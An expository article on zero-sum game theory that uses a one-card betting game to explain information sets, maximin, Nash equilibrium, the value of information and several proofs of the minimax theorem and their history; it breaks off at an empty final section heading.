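# Maximin, Nash equilibrium and the minimax theorem in games with open and with hidden information

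## Games with open and with hidden information

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which several people make choices and each person's result depends on the choices of all. Chess has perfect information, meaning that whoever is to move knows everything that has happened in the game so far. Poker has imperfect, or hidden, information, meaning that a player may have to move without knowing some earlier move or deal, such as which cards the opponent holds.

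Much of the theory of two-player games rests on maximin strategies, Nash equilibria and the minimax theorem, which connects the two. A maximin strategy makes a player's worst case as good as possible. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem in 1928 for games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In these games, the best average result that one player can guarantee equals the lowest average result to which the other can hold that player. Textbooks state all of this in the same words for chess and poker. To explain why this is possible, we need an exact definition of a game, including how it represents what the players know.

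### The game tree

A game is usually written as a tree. Each point in the tree is a position, and each line leading out of it is a legal move. A position stands for the whole sequence of moves that led to it, so two move orders that produce the same arrangement on a chessboard lead to different positions. In *Foundations of extensive-form games* (Farina, 2024), exactly one participant moves at every position that does not end the game. When dice or a shuffled pack determine the move, that participant is chance, a fictitious player who picks among the moves with fixed, known probabilities. Each ending gives each player a numerical payoff.

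A game is zero-sum if the two players' payoffs add up to zero at every ending. One player's payoff is then the other's with the sign reversed, so a single number per ending records both. Games with any other fixed total can be treated the same way. Schmid (2021) notes in *Search in Imperfect Information Games* that shifting the payoffs to make the total zero has no effect on how anyone should play. Chess is zero-sum in this sense because the payoffs always add up to one, with one point for a win and half a point each for a draw.

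In chess it would be enough to rank a win above a draw and a draw above a loss. Ranking is not enough once a result can depend on luck, because it does not settle whether a certain draw is better than an even chance of winning or losing. This is why Bonanno's open-access textbook *Game Theory* (2015) treats games with ranked outcomes first and introduces numerical payoffs only later, for players who must compare lotteries. With numerical payoffs, a player can compare expected payoffs, which are averages of the payoffs at the possible endings, weighted by the probability of each ending.

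### Information sets

To represent what the players see, the theory adds information sets to the game tree. An information set is a group of positions that the player to move cannot tell apart. Each position at which a player moves belongs to exactly one of that player's information sets. All positions in a set must offer the same moves, since otherwise the player could tell them apart by the options available. A game has perfect information when every information set contains a single position.

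Players can gain information as a game goes on. In the Monty Hall problem, a host hides a car behind one of three doors and goats behind the other two, and a guest picks a door. Strass (2026), in *Games with Missing Information*, writes out the guest's information sets. After the guest picks door 1, the set contains three positions, one for each door that may hide the car. When the host then opens door 2 and shows a goat, the guest's next information set contains only two positions, with the car behind door 1 or door 3.

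Luck and hidden information are separate features of a game, though they are easy to confuse because card games have both. Backgammon has chance and perfect information, since players throw the dice in full view. In Battleship, players choose where to place their ships, without dice, and hide them from each other.

Simultaneous moves are also a case of hidden information, even though only one player moves at a time in a game tree. Strass's example is a penalty kick. The keeper moves first in the tree and jumps left or right. The kicker moves second, but the two positions that can follow the jump form one information set, so the kicker has to shoot without knowing which way the keeper went, as if both had moved at once. Schmid treats rock-paper-scissors this way and gets a tree of thirteen positions, nine of them endings, in which each player has a single information set. Chess with simultaneous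 moves would likewise be a game of hidden information, even though both players can see every piece.

### The one-card betting game

A very small game can show most of the effects of hidden information. *Stripped-Down Poker* (Reiley, Urbancic and Walker, 2008) presents it as a classroom exercise on bluffing, and in *Covering Your Posterior* Turocy describes having his students play it with a deck of aces and kings. The rules are as follows.

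Two players each stake 1. Chance deals player 1 a card that is High or Low, each with probability 1/2. Only player 1 sees it. Player 1 then either folds, which gives up the stake whatever the card is, or bets 1 more. After a bet, player 2 either folds, giving up the stake, or calls by adding 1. If player 2 calls, player 1 shows the card and wins with High or loses with Low.

| Card | Player 1 | Player 2 | Payoff to player 1 |
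|---|---|---|---|
| High | folds | – | −1 |
| High | bets | folds | +1 |
| High | bets | calls | +2 |
| Low | folds | – | −1 |
| Low | bets | folds | +1 |
| Low | bets | calls | −2 |

The game is zero-sum, so player 2 receives the same amounts with the sign reversed. Besides these six endings, the tree has five positions: the deal, two where player 1 moves and two where player 2 moves. Player 1 has seen the card, so player 1's two positions are separate information sets. The only hidden information in the game is the card, which player 2 can't see, so the positions "High, then a bet" and "Low, then a bet" form one information set for player 2.

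### Pure, mixed and behaviour strategies

A pure strategy is a complete plan that names one move at each of a player's information sets. It has to cover situations that may never arise, such as what to do with Low when the card turns out to be High. The number of pure strategies is the product of the numbers of moves at the player's information sets. Player 1 has two sets with two moves each, and so four pure strategies:

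- always bet;
- bet only with High;
- bet only with Low;
- always fold.

Player 2 has one information set and two pure strategies, call and fold. "Call if the card is Low" is not a strategy for player 2, because a pure strategy assigns one move to each information set and player 2's only set contains both cards.

The number of pure strategies grows fast. In *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*, Harold Kuhn analysed a game in which two players each draw one card from a pack of three and then play a single short round of betting. For each card, the first player can pass and then fold if the second player bets, pass and then match the bet, or bet at once. With three plans for each of three cards, the first player has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 pure strategies. The second player has two possible responses to a pass and two to a bet, which makes four plans per card and 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 pure strategies.

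Players can also randomise in two ways. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies. The player draws one complete plan before play begins and follows it throughout. A behaviour strategy is a separate probability distribution over moves at each information set, and the player draws a move on reaching that set. Behaviour strategies can take far fewer numbers to write down. By Strass's count, a player with *k* information sets and *m* moves at each may need *m* to the power *k* numbers for a mixed strategy, but only *m* times *k* for a behaviour strategy. Kuhn solved his game first with mixed strategies and then with behaviour strategies. After he discarded the clearly bad plans, three probabilities described the first player's choices and two described the second's.

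In the betting game, player 1 can toss a coin before the deal to choose between always betting and always folding, or look at the card first and then toss the coin to decide whether to bet. Both methods give every ending the same probability, because in any one hand player 1 uses only the half of the plan that fits the card. Whether the two methods agree in larger games depends on perfect recall, the condition that no player ever forgets what he or she knew or did earlier in the game.

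Behaviour strategies also give a compact formula for the whole game. Let player 1 bet with probability $h$ on High and $\ell$ on Low, and let player 2 call with probability $c$. A bet with High earns 2 if player 2 calls and 1 otherwise, so on average $2c + (1-c) = 1+c$. A bet with Low earns $-2c + (1-c) = 1-3c$. Folding costs 1 with either card. Player 1's expected payoff is therefore

$$\tfrac12\big[h(1+c) - (1-h)\big] + \tfrac12\big[\ell(1-3c) - (1-\ell)\big].$$

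For example, if player 1 always bets and player 2 always calls, all three probabilities are 1 and the expected payoff is ½ · 2 + ½ · (−2) = 0.

### The same game with the card face up

If chance instead deals the card face up, both players see it. The positions, moves, deal probabilities and six payoffs stay the same. The only change is that player 2's information set splits into two, one for each card. Farina alters Kuhn's poker in a similar way by having the dealer show the first player the second player's card, and there too only the information sets change.

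With two information sets, player 2 has four pure strategies: call both cards, call only High, call only Low, and fold to both. Player 1 still has four. Sakos (2025), in *Foundations of Extensive Form Games*, draws a small tree with and without an information set that joins two positions, and the number of pure strategies likewise rises from two to four when the positions are separated.

The probability of calling in the formula may now differ from card to card, so we write $c_H$ for it in the first bracket and $c_L$ in the second. The game with the hidden card is the face-up game with the added restriction $c_H = c_L$. This restriction hurts player 2, who minimizes player 1's payoff by never calling against High and always calling against Low. Player 2 can do both when the card is face up, but must use a single probability for both cards when it is hidden. Raising that probability lowers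 player 1's payoff against Low and increases it against High.

### Uncertainty about the rules

So far both players have known the rules and all the payoffs, but in many real conflicts they do not. A firm in a price war may not know its rival's costs, and an army may not know how many guns the other side has. Game theorists call this incomplete information. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, Harsanyi (1967) warns against confusing it with imperfect information. Players have incomplete information when they do not fully know the rules of the game, and imperfect information when they do not fully know the earlier moves, including those of chance.

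Incomplete information looks much harder to handle, because the first firm has to guess the second firm's costs, then what the second firm believes about the first firm's costs, then what the second firm believes about that guess, and so on. Harsanyi avoided this regress in two steps. He first turned every kind of ignorance about the rules into ignorance about payoffs. For example, if one player does not know whether an option is open to the other, the modeller can treat it as open and leave that player unsure whether its payoff is so bad that the other would never take it. He then added a chance move at the start of the game that sets the payoffs, and each player sees only their own part of the result. The result is a game of ordinary hidden information, because everybody knows the rules but the players have not seen all of an earlier chance move.

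The betting game can also be described without the card. Player 1 knows whether a called bet will earn 2 or cost 2, while player 2 does not know and considers the two cases equally likely. The tree is the same as before.

The replacement requires the players' beliefs to be consistent, meaning that each player's probabilities follow from one common distribution given that player's own information. Two players who have the same information but assign different probabilities to the same event do not meet this requirement. Harsanyi treats such cases separately.

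### Solution concepts

A tree, its payoffs and its information sets describe a game but not which strategies the players should choose. A solution concept is a rule that picks out the strategies that meet a stated requirement. A simple one is the best response, a strategy that earns the most against a given strategy of the opponent. Maximin and Nash equilibrium matter most here.

All three definitions use the strategies available to each player and the expected payoff of each combination of strategies. Information sets enter only through the definition of a strategy, as the restriction $c_H = c_L$ showed.

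Other results do depend explicitly on what the players know. Bonanno states that in any finite two-player game with perfect information that ends in a win, a loss or a draw, such as noughts and crosses, either one player has a strategy that guarantees a win, or both have strategies that guarantee at least a draw. Rock-paper-scissors meets every condition of this theorem except perfect information, and the conclusion fails because each pure strategy loses to another, so none guarantees even a draw.

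Schmid illustrates the contrast with three kinds of chess: the ordinary game, one in which each player cannot see the opponent's pieces on part of the board, and one with simultaneous moves. He writes that optimal strategies exist in all three and offer the same guarantees. In the second and third, however, a player may have to randomise to play optimally, and optimal strategies are harder to compute. Which definitions and theorems refer to what the players know?

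## Maximin: the best guarantee a player can secure

Let $S$ be the set of player 1's strategies and $T$ the set of player 2's. Let $u(s,t)$ be player 1's expected payoff when they use $s$ and $t$. In a zero-sum game player 2 receives $-u(s,t)$, so player 1 wants $u$ to be large and player 2 wants it to be small. The function $u$ is enough to define a best response, a guarantee and a maximin strategy.

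Player 1's best response to $t$ is a strategy that reaches $\max_{s\in S} u(s,t)$, and player 2's best response to $s$ is one that reaches $\min_{t\in T} u(s,t)$. The guarantee of $s$ is what it earns when player 2 makes the most damaging reply:

$$g(s)=\min_{t\in T} u(s,t).$$

A maximin strategy is one with the highest guarantee, and that guarantee is the max-min, $\max_{s}\min_{t} u(s,t)$.

Player 2 faces the same problem with payoff $-u(s,t)$. Against $t$, player 1 can earn at most $\max_{s} u(s,t)$, which we call the ceiling of $t$. Player 2's guarantee from $t$ is the negative of this ceiling, so player 2's maximin strategy is the one with the lowest ceiling. That lowest ceiling is the min-max, $\min_{t}\max_{s} u(s,t)$.

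None of these formulas contains an information set, because what the players can see affects only which strategies belong to $S$ and $T$. Schmid states the definitions for games of perfect information and later repeats them unchanged for games of hidden information.

Maximin is a cautious standard. Schmid illustrates it with a chess player who cares only about captured pieces and must choose between two moves. One wins a pawn whatever the opponent replies, while the other wins a rook against almost every reply but loses the queen to one. A player following maximin picks the first, however unlikely the opponent is to find that reply.

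### Max-min is never more than min-max

For any pair of strategies $s$ and $t$,

$$\min_{t'} u(s,t') \;\le\; u(s,t) \;\le\; \max_{s'} u(s',t).$$

The left side is the guarantee of $s$ and the right side is the ceiling of $t$. No guarantee of player 1 can therefore exceed any ceiling of player 2, and this includes the highest guarantee and the lowest ceiling:

$$\max_{s}\min_{t} u(s,t) \;\le\; \min_{t}\max_{s} u(s,t).$$

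The proof assumes only that both sides measure the same payoff, so it holds with open or hidden information and with pure or mixed strategies. The inequality can also be read in terms of who commits first. The max-min is what player 1 earns by announcing a strategy before player 2 replies, and the min-max is what player 1 earns when player 2 announces first. The max-min cannot be larger, because knowing the other player's strategy before choosing is never a disadvantage.

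### Some best response is always pure

Suppose player 1 uses a mixed strategy $\sigma$, which picks each pure strategy $s$ with probability $\sigma(s)$. Against a fixed $t$ it earns

$$u(\sigma,t)=\sum_{s}\sigma(s)\,u(s,t).$$

The expected payoff of $\sigma$ against $t$ is an average of the payoffs of pure strategies, and an average cannot exceed its largest term. At least one pure strategy therefore does as well against $t$ as $\sigma$ does, so some best response to any fixed strategy is pure. Randomising never helps against an opponent whose strategy is fixed. It can help only by raising the player's guarantee, because there the opponent's reply depends on the player's strategy.

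The same argument applies to player 2's replies. To find the guarantee of a mixed strategy, we need to check only the opponent's pure strategies, as Karlin and Peres (2015) note in *Game Theory, Alive*. In the one-card betting game, the guarantee is the smaller of the payoff against a call and the payoff against a fold.

To work out a best response with perfect information, Schmid explains, a player needs to know only how the opponent will act at later positions. With hidden information, the player also needs to know how the opponent acts at earlier positions, because that determines how likely each position in an information set is. Suppose player 1 always bets with High and bets with Low with probability $\ell$. After a bet, the card is High with probability $1/(1+\ell)$. If $\ell=0$, a bet always means High and player 2 should fold. If $\ell=1$, the two cards are equally likely, so calling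 loses nothing on average and player 2 should call. The best response switches from folding to calling at $\ell=1/3$, where the card is High three times in four and calling loses $2\cdot\tfrac34-2\cdot\tfrac14=1$ on average, the same as folding.

### Open information: working back from the end

With perfect information neither player needs to randomise. The proof is by backward induction, which numbers every position from the endings back to the start. Each ending gets player 1's payoff. Once all of a position's successors have numbers, the position gets the largest of them if player 1 moves there, the smallest if player 2 does, and their probability-weighted average if chance does. Where a player moves, we also mark a move that leads to the chosen number. In a finite tree this gives the start a number $v$.

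Player 1's marked moves make up a pure strategy that guarantees at least $v$. To prove this, we show that from every position this strategy earns at least the number on that position. This is true at the endings. If it is true of all the successors of a position, it is also true of the position, because player 1 moves to a successor with the same number, player 2 can move only to successors with the same number or a higher one, and chance yields the average. By the same argument with the players exchanged, player 2's marked moves hold player 1 to at most $v$. Since no guarantee exceeds any ceiling, both strategies are maximin strategies, even when the players may randomise.

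In the one-card game with the card face up, player 2 folds against High, losing 1 instead of 2, and calls against Low, winning 2. Player 1 therefore bets with High, winning 1, and folds with Low, losing 1 instead of 2. The average over the deal is $\tfrac12\cdot 1+\tfrac12\cdot(-1)=0$, so the value of the face-up game is 0.

If every ending is a win, a draw or a loss, with payoffs 1, 0 and −1, and there are no chance moves, then $v$ is one of these three numbers. This proves the result that Bonanno states for games such as noughts and crosses. Textbooks usually call it Zermelo's theorem, after Ernst Zermelo's 1913 paper on chess, and many say he proved it by backward induction. Schwalbe and Walker (1997) translated the paper in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory* and found that most modern accounts misdescribe it.

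Zermelo considered two-player games with opposed interests, no chance moves and finitely many positions. He assumed no stopping rule, so play could go on forever, which he counted as a draw. He did not use backward induction, which needs endings to start from. Instead, for a given position, he defined a set of lines of play by which White wins whatever Black does. White can force a win exactly when such a nonempty set exists. Otherwise, White may still have lines that put off defeat forever, which secures a draw. If it has none, Black can force a win. Zermelo left open which case applies to the starting position of chess, and remarked that with an exact answer chess "would of course lose the character of a game at all".

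Zermelo mainly wanted to know how long a forced win takes. He argued that it never takes more moves than there are positions, because in a longer win some position would occur twice, and White could have played the first time as he did the second. The Hungarian mathematician Dénes König objected in 1927 that this assumes Black also replies the same way both times. His compatriot László Kalmár fixed this gap in the proof a year or so later and clearly stated the theorem now named after Zermelo. Schwalbe and Walker trace the first proof by backward induction to the 1944 book by von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern.

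Every finite game of perfect information, with any number of players and any payoffs, has a Nash equilibrium in pure strategies. This general result came from Kuhn in 1950, according to Apt and Simon in *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information*.

### Hidden information: a gap between pure strategies

When the card is hidden, player 2 has to make one choice for both cards. The payoff matrix, which lists player 1's expected payoff for each pair of pure strategies, is small enough to write out.

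| Player 1's strategy | Player 2 calls | Player 2 folds | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| always bet | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| bet only with High | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| bet only with Low | −3/2 | 0 | −3/2 |
| always fold | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| **Ceiling** | 1/2 | 1 | |

With pure strategies, player 1 can guarantee at best 0, and player 2 can at best limit the loss to 1/2, by calling. These guarantees don't determine where between 0 and 1/2 the payoff will fall, and the best responses form a cycle. If player 1 always bets, player 2 should call. If player 2 calls, player 1 should bet only with High. Player 2 should then fold to every bet, and if player 2 always folds, player 1 should always bet.

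Randomising closes the gap. Player 1 should always bet with High, because betting earns $1+c$ when player 2 calls with probability $c$, while folding costs 1. If player 1 also bets with Low with probability $\ell$, the expected payoff is

$$\tfrac12\big[2\ell + c(1-3\ell)\big].$$

This is $\ell$ if player 2 always folds and $(1-\ell)/2$ if player 2 always calls. The guarantee is the smaller of the two. The first rises with $\ell$ and the second falls, so the guarantee is highest where they are equal, at $\ell=1/3$. Always betting with High and betting one time in three with Low therefore secures 1/3. The term with $c$ disappears at this value of $\ell$, so player 2's choice makes no difference.

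Player 2 can hold player 1 to the same amount. If player 2 calls with probability $c$, player 1 earns $1-c$ by always betting and $c/2$ by betting only with High. The other two pure strategies always earn less than the better of these two. The larger of $1-c$ and $c/2$ is lowest at $c=2/3$, where both equal 1/3. Since player 1 can guarantee 1/3 and player 2 can hold player 1 to 1/3, the value of the game is 1/3. The minimax theorem states that, in every finite two-player zero-sum game where the players may randomise, the most player 1 can guarantee equals the lowest amount to which player 2 can hold player 1.

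The bluffs themselves earn nothing extra. When player 2 calls two times in three, a bet with Low earns $1-3c=-1$ on average, the same as folding. Player 1's profit comes from High, which earns $1+c=5/3$ instead of the 1 it earns with the card face up, because player 2 can no longer safely fold to every bet.

Even in a game without chance, pure strategies can leave a gap between the two players' guarantees. In Karlin and Peres's game Pick-a-Hand, one player hides either one coin in the left hand or two coins in the right, and the other picks a hand and keeps any coins in it. With pure strategies, the chooser can guarantee only 0 and the hider can limit the loss only to 1. If each player chooses the left hand at random with probability 2/3, the chooser guarantees an expected gain of at least 2/3 and the hider an expected loss of at most 2/3.

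### How many moves a player has to mix

In no-limit poker a player may have thousands of possible bet sizes. Schmid, Moravcik and Hladik (2014), in *Bounding the Support Size in Extensive Form Games with Imperfect Information*, proved an upper limit on how many moves an equilibrium needs to use, which depends on how much information is hidden. In the simplest case, the players see every move and only the cards dealt at the start are secret. Suppose the player to move could hold any of $m$ hands and the opponent any of $n$. Then some equilibrium uses at most $m+n$ moves at that point, counted across all of that player's hands, however many moves the rules allow.

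The proof starts from any equilibrium and rescales it. Each move gets a factor, and the player multiplies the move's probability by that factor whatever hand they hold. Because the factor is the same for all hands, the opponent learns exactly as much from seeing the move as before, and the later play remains optimal. The factors must satisfy one linear equation for each of the player's hands, so that the probabilities still add up to one, and one for each of the opponent's hands, so that the opponent's earlier choices remain worthwhile. If such a system has a nonnegative solution, it has one with at most as many nonzero factors as equations, and the player drops every move whose factor is zero.

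In Texas hold'em each player starts with two of 52 cards, which makes 1,326 possible hands, so the limit for two players is 2,652 moves. The rules of a 2014 computer poker competition allowed up to 20,000 moves at some points. In the first betting round only 169 hands are essentially different, so the limit falls to 338. If player 1 in the one-card game could choose among a hundred bet sizes, two moves would still be enough, since there are two cards and player 2 has not yet acted.

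This is an upper limit on how many moves a player needs to mix, and the number needed can be lower. In chess, once both sides have moved, each player has one possible state and the formula gives a limit of two moves, but backward induction shows that one is enough.

### What it is worth to see more

Giving a player more information means splitting one or more of that player's information sets. Let $S$ be player 1's strategies before the split and $S'$ those after it. Every strategy in $S$ is still available in $S'$, because player 1 can make the same choice in both parts of a divided set. Player 2's strategies have not changed. It follows that

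$$\max_{s\in S'}\min_{t\in T}u(s,t)\;\ge\;\max_{s\in S}\min_{t\in T}u(s,t),$$

since the maximum on the left runs over a larger set. More information never lowers a player's guarantee.

The one-card game shows how much it can add. Its value to player 1 depends on who sees the card:

| | Player 2 does not see it | Player 2 sees it |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 sees it** | 1/3 | 0 |
| **Player 1 does not see it** | 0 | −1/2 |

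If neither player sees the card, player 1 bets, player 2 calls, and the average payoff is 0. If only player 2 sees it, player 2 folds against High and calls against Low. Player 1 still bets, because betting loses only 1/2 on average, while folding loses 1. Turning the card face up in the original game lowers the value from 1/3 to 0, so seeing the card is worth 1/3 to player 2.

A player can still do worse by using private information if the opponent can infer it from the player's move. In an example from Karlin and Peres, a fair coin decides which of two payoff matrices applies. Player 1 learns the result and moves first, and player 2 sees the move but not the coin. If player 1 takes the better row of whichever matrix applies, the choice reveals the result and player 1 earns only 1.5 on average, compared with 2.5 from always choosing the second row. Learning the result does not lower player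 1's guarantee, because player 1 can still ignore it.

*Zero-Sum Games involving Teams against Teams* (2022) points out that "just ignore it" is too quick as a proof for games, though the conclusion is right. Ignoring a piece of information changes nothing else for a single decision-maker, but in a game the opponent may act differently, knowing that the player has it. The inequality above answers this objection for finite games, because a guarantee already allows for every reply the opponent could make.

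A theorem by Pęski, reported in *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games and a Partial Converse* (Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel, 2020), gives a result in the other direction. It compares two ways of informing the players of a zero-sum game when each player's signal depends only on the unknown facts and on separate noise. The first way is at least as good for player 1 in every such game only if it gives player 1 a signal at least as informative as the second does, and player 2 a signal no more informative.

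Outside zero-sum games, more information can leave everybody worse off. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel give an example by Bassan and colleagues in which two players guess whether a card is red or black, and the second hears the first one's guess before answering. If they name the same colour, each gets $2. If they name different colours, the one who is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing. When neither has seen the card, the second player names the opposite colour and each expects $3. When both have seen it, both name the true colour and each gets $2. Player 1's guarantee is $2 in both versions, even though player 1 expects $3 when neither has seen the card. Player 2's guarantee falls from $3 to $2 because player 1 has seen the card too.

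## The minimax theorem and its proof

In the one-card betting game, player 1's highest guarantee and player 2's lowest ceiling are both 1/3. The minimax theorem states that these two numbers are equal for every payoff matrix if the players may randomise.

Suppose the matrix has $m$ rows and $n$ columns, and let $a_{ij}$ be player 1's expected payoff in row $i$ and column $j$. A mixed strategy of player 1 consists of probabilities $p=(p_1,\dots,p_m)$ for the rows, and a mixed strategy of player 2 consists of probabilities $q=(q_1,\dots,q_n)$ for the columns. The players draw independently, so the expected payoff is

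$$u(p,q)=\sum_{i}\sum_{j} p_i\,a_{ij}\,q_j ,$$

and the theorem is the equation

$$\max_p\min_q u(p,q)=\min_q\max_p u(p,q).$$

We already know that the left side cannot exceed the right, so a proof only has to show that it is not smaller. Holzman (2025) points out in *The Minimax Property in Infinite Two-Person Win-Lose Games* that this equality removes the advantage of committing second when players use mixed strategies, as long as the second player learns only the opponent's probabilities and not the result of the draw.

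The minimax theorem is not obvious, and the French mathematician Émile Borel, who worked on games before von Neumann published anything on them, doubted it. *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem* (Kjeldsen, 2001) traces his attempts. Borel asked whether a player in a symmetric game always has a mixed strategy that avoids an expected loss. He found in 1921 that the answer is yes with three pure strategies, and by 1923 that the same holds with five. He still expected the answer to be no for large numbers of strategies, and in 1926 he left the question open.

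### Two linear programs

A linear program is the problem of making a linear expression as large or as small as possible when its variables must satisfy linear inequalities. Each player's search for a maximin strategy has this form. To find the guarantee of a mixed strategy, we need to check only the opponent's pure strategies, so player 1 looks for probabilities $p$ and the largest number $v$ such that

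$$\sum_i p_i\,a_{ij}\ge v\quad\text{for every column } j.$$

Player 2 looks for probabilities $q$ and the smallest number $w$ such that

$$\sum_j a_{ij}\,q_j\le w\quad\text{for every row } i.$$

Player 1's program has one inequality for each of player 2's probabilities, and the reverse is also true. Take any $p$ and $v$ that satisfy player 1's inequalities and any $q$ and $w$ that satisfy player 2's. Multiply player 1's inequality for column $j$ by $q_j$ and add up the results. The $q_j$ add up to one, so the right side is still $v$, and we get

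$$v\;\le\;\sum_j q_j\sum_i p_i\,a_{ij}\;=\;\sum_i p_i\sum_j a_{ij}\,q_j\;\le\; w.$$

Every choice of $q$ therefore gives an upper limit on what player 1 can guarantee, and player 2's program finds the lowest such limit. Two programs related in this way are dual to each other. By the strong duality theorem of linear programming, if each program of a dual pair has at least one solution that satisfies its inequalities, their best values are equal. Both programs here have such a solution, because any $p$ works if $v$ is the smallest number in the matrix, and any $q$ works if $w$ is the largest. The best $v$ therefore equals the best $w$, which is the minimax theorem. Von Stengel (2023), in *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality*, describes this as the standard way to derive the theorem from duality.

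The one-card game shows what the multipliers mean. In its matrix, "always bet" earns player 1 more in both columns than "always fold" or "bet only with Low", so player 1 never loses by shifting probability from those two rows to "always bet". Removing them leaves a two-by-two matrix.

| Player 1's strategy | Player 2 calls | Player 2 folds |
|---|---|---|
| always bet | 0 | 1 |
| bet only with High | 1/2 | 0 |

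Let player 1 choose "always bet" with probability $p$ and "bet only with High" otherwise. The two inequalities are $(1-p)/2\ge v$ for a call and $p\ge v$ for a fold. Multiply the one for a call by 2/3 and the one for a fold by 1/3, and add:

$$\tfrac13(1-p)+\tfrac13 p=\tfrac13\;\ge\; v.$$

The unknown $p$ cancels, so no strategy of player 1 can guarantee more than 1/3. Choosing $p=1/3$, which means always betting with High and betting one time in three with Low, guarantees exactly 1/3.

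Player 2, who calls with probability $c$, minimizes $w$ subject to $1-c\le w$ and $c/2\le w$. Multiplying these inequalities by 1/3 and 2/3 and adding them gives $\tfrac13\le w$, and $c=2/3$ attains this bound. The multipliers in each player's program are the other player's optimal probabilities, so each player's optimal strategy gives a short proof that the other cannot do better.

### A direct proof by induction

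The argument so far depends on the strong duality theorem, which needs its own proof. In 1946 the American mathematician Lynn Loomis published a proof of the minimax theorem that does not use that theorem. It needs only averages and an induction on the size of the matrix. Von Stengel reproduces this proof and thinks it should be standard in textbooks.

Let $v^*$ be player 1's highest guarantee and $p^*$ a strategy that reaches it. Let $w^*$ be player 2's lowest ceiling and $q^*$ a strategy that reaches it. Such strategies exist because guarantees and ceilings change continuously with the probabilities, which range over a closed and bounded set. We know that $v^*\le w^*$ and want to show that they are equal.

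The theorem is trivial for a matrix with one row and one column, since there is only one payoff. Assume that it holds for every matrix with a smaller total number of rows and columns. Every row gives a payoff of at most $w^*$ against $q^*$, and every column gives a payoff of at least $v^*$ against $p^*$. If all of these are equalities, then $u(p^*,q^*)$ equals both $w^*$ and $v^*$, which proves the theorem.

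Otherwise some row earns less than $w^*$ against $q^*$, or some column yields more than $v^*$ against $p^*$. The same argument covers both cases with the players exchanged, so suppose that row $k$ earns less than $w^*$ against $q^*$. Some other row must earn exactly $w^*$, since otherwise the ceiling of $q^*$ would be lower than $w^*$. We can therefore delete row $k$ and still have at least one row. By assumption this smaller matrix has a value $\bar v$, and player 2 has a strategy $\bar q$ that holds every remaining row to at most $\bar v$. Removing one of player 1's options cannot raise player 1's guarantee, so $\bar v\le v^*$.

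Suppose $\bar v$ were less than $w^*$. Player 2 could then follow $\bar q$ with a small probability $\varepsilon$ and $q^*$ the rest of the time. Each remaining row would earn at most

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,w^*+\varepsilon\,\bar v\;<\;w^*.$$

Row $k$ yields less than $w^*$ against $q^*$, so if $\varepsilon$ is small enough it also yields less than $w^*$ against this mixture. Every row would then yield less than $w^*$, which is impossible because $w^*$ is the lowest ceiling player 2 can achieve. So $\bar v\ge w^*$. Together the inequalities give $w^*\le\bar v\le v^*\le w^*$, so all three values are equal.

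In the one-card matrix, "always fold" and "bet only with Low" both earn −1 against player 2's optimal strategy, below 1/3. The proof deletes rows like these.

### Von Neumann's proof and later ones

Von Neumann's 1928 proof is much harder, partly because it covers more than payoff matrices. As Kjeldsen explains, he considered any continuous function of the two players' probabilities that meets a weak convexity condition. This condition requires that if two strategies of player 1 both earn at least some amount against a given strategy of player 2, every mixture of them does too, and likewise for player 2. Expected payoffs meet this condition because they are averages.

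He wrote the maximum as a chain of maxima over one probability at a time, did the same with the minimum, and proved that a single maximum and a single minimum next to each other can be swapped. Repeating this swap turns the max-min into the min-max.

In a single exchange only two numbers vary, one for each player, and von Neumann had to find a saddle point, a pair of numbers that are best replies to each other. Player 2's best replies to any number of player 1 fill an interval, and vice versa. Player 1's best replies to all of player 2's best replies to a number $\xi$ also form an interval, and von Neumann showed that for some $\xi$ this interval contains $\xi$ itself. That $\xi$ is a best reply to one of player 2's best replies to it, so the two numbers form a saddle point.

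Readers today recognise this as a fixed-point argument, a proof that a given operation leaves some point unchanged. Historians have often credited von Neumann with recognising this in 1928, and with seeing that the theorem concerns systems of linear inequalities. Kjeldsen disputes both claims, since the 1928 paper mentions neither fixed points nor such systems. Von Neumann made the connection only in 1937, in a paper on a growing economy, where he proved a general fixed-point theorem and called the link between the economic problem and games odd. The French mathematician Jean Ville gave the first purely algebraic proof in 1938.

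Morgenstern came across Ville's article by chance in a library, and he and von Neumann adopted a similar method for their 1944 book. Their main tool is a theorem about any matrix. Either player 2 has a mixed strategy that holds player 1 to zero or less, or player 1 has one that earns more than zero against every column. So zero cannot lie strictly between the max-min and the min-max. Subtracting any number $w$ from every payoff lowers both by $w$, so $w$ cannot lie strictly between them either. Since this is true of every $w$, the max-min and the min-max are equal.

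In 1953 the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet argued that Borel had founded game theory, and that the minimax theorem mattered less than people thought because it follows easily from older results on inequalities. Von Neumann replied that "there could be no theory of games on these bases without that theorem". Borel had introduced pure and mixed strategies first. Kjeldsen thinks Borel missed the theorem because he looked for one player's safe strategy and never considered both players' mixed strategies together.

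### From games back to linear programming

In October 1947 the American mathematician George Dantzig explained his new ideas on linear programming to von Neumann, who responded with a lecture on duality. Von Neumann suspected that duality was equivalent to the minimax theorem. The proof above derives the minimax theorem from duality. The converse has a more complicated history, which von Stengel describes.

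In 1951 Dantzig published an argument that the minimax theorem implies linear programming duality. From any linear program he built a symmetric zero-sum game with one strategy for each inequality, one for each variable and one extra. The value of this game is zero. Suppose an optimal strategy uses the extra strategy with probability $t$. If $t$ is positive, dividing the other probabilities by $t$ gives optimal solutions to the program and its dual. If $t$ is zero, the optimal strategy may give no information about the program. Dantzig knew of this gap. The natural way to fill it is to assume that if the extra strategy is a best response to every optimal strategy, then some optimal strategy uses it with positive probability. Von Stengel shows that this assumption is strong enough to prove duality directly, without any game, so adding it does not show that duality follows from the minimax theorem.

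Ilan Adler closed the gap in 2013, and von Stengel later found a more direct proof. Von Stengel also added a row to Dantzig's game so that every maximin strategy gives either optimal solutions or a proof that none exist. For finite matrices, the minimax theorem and linear programming duality therefore imply each other. *On the Equivalence of Zero-Sum Games and Conic Programs* (Dimou, 2023) extends the comparison to a large class of games with infinitely many strategies. Duality still implies the minimax theorem there, but the converse fails in one special case, which can arise only when the value of the game is zero.

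### Turning a game tree into a matrix

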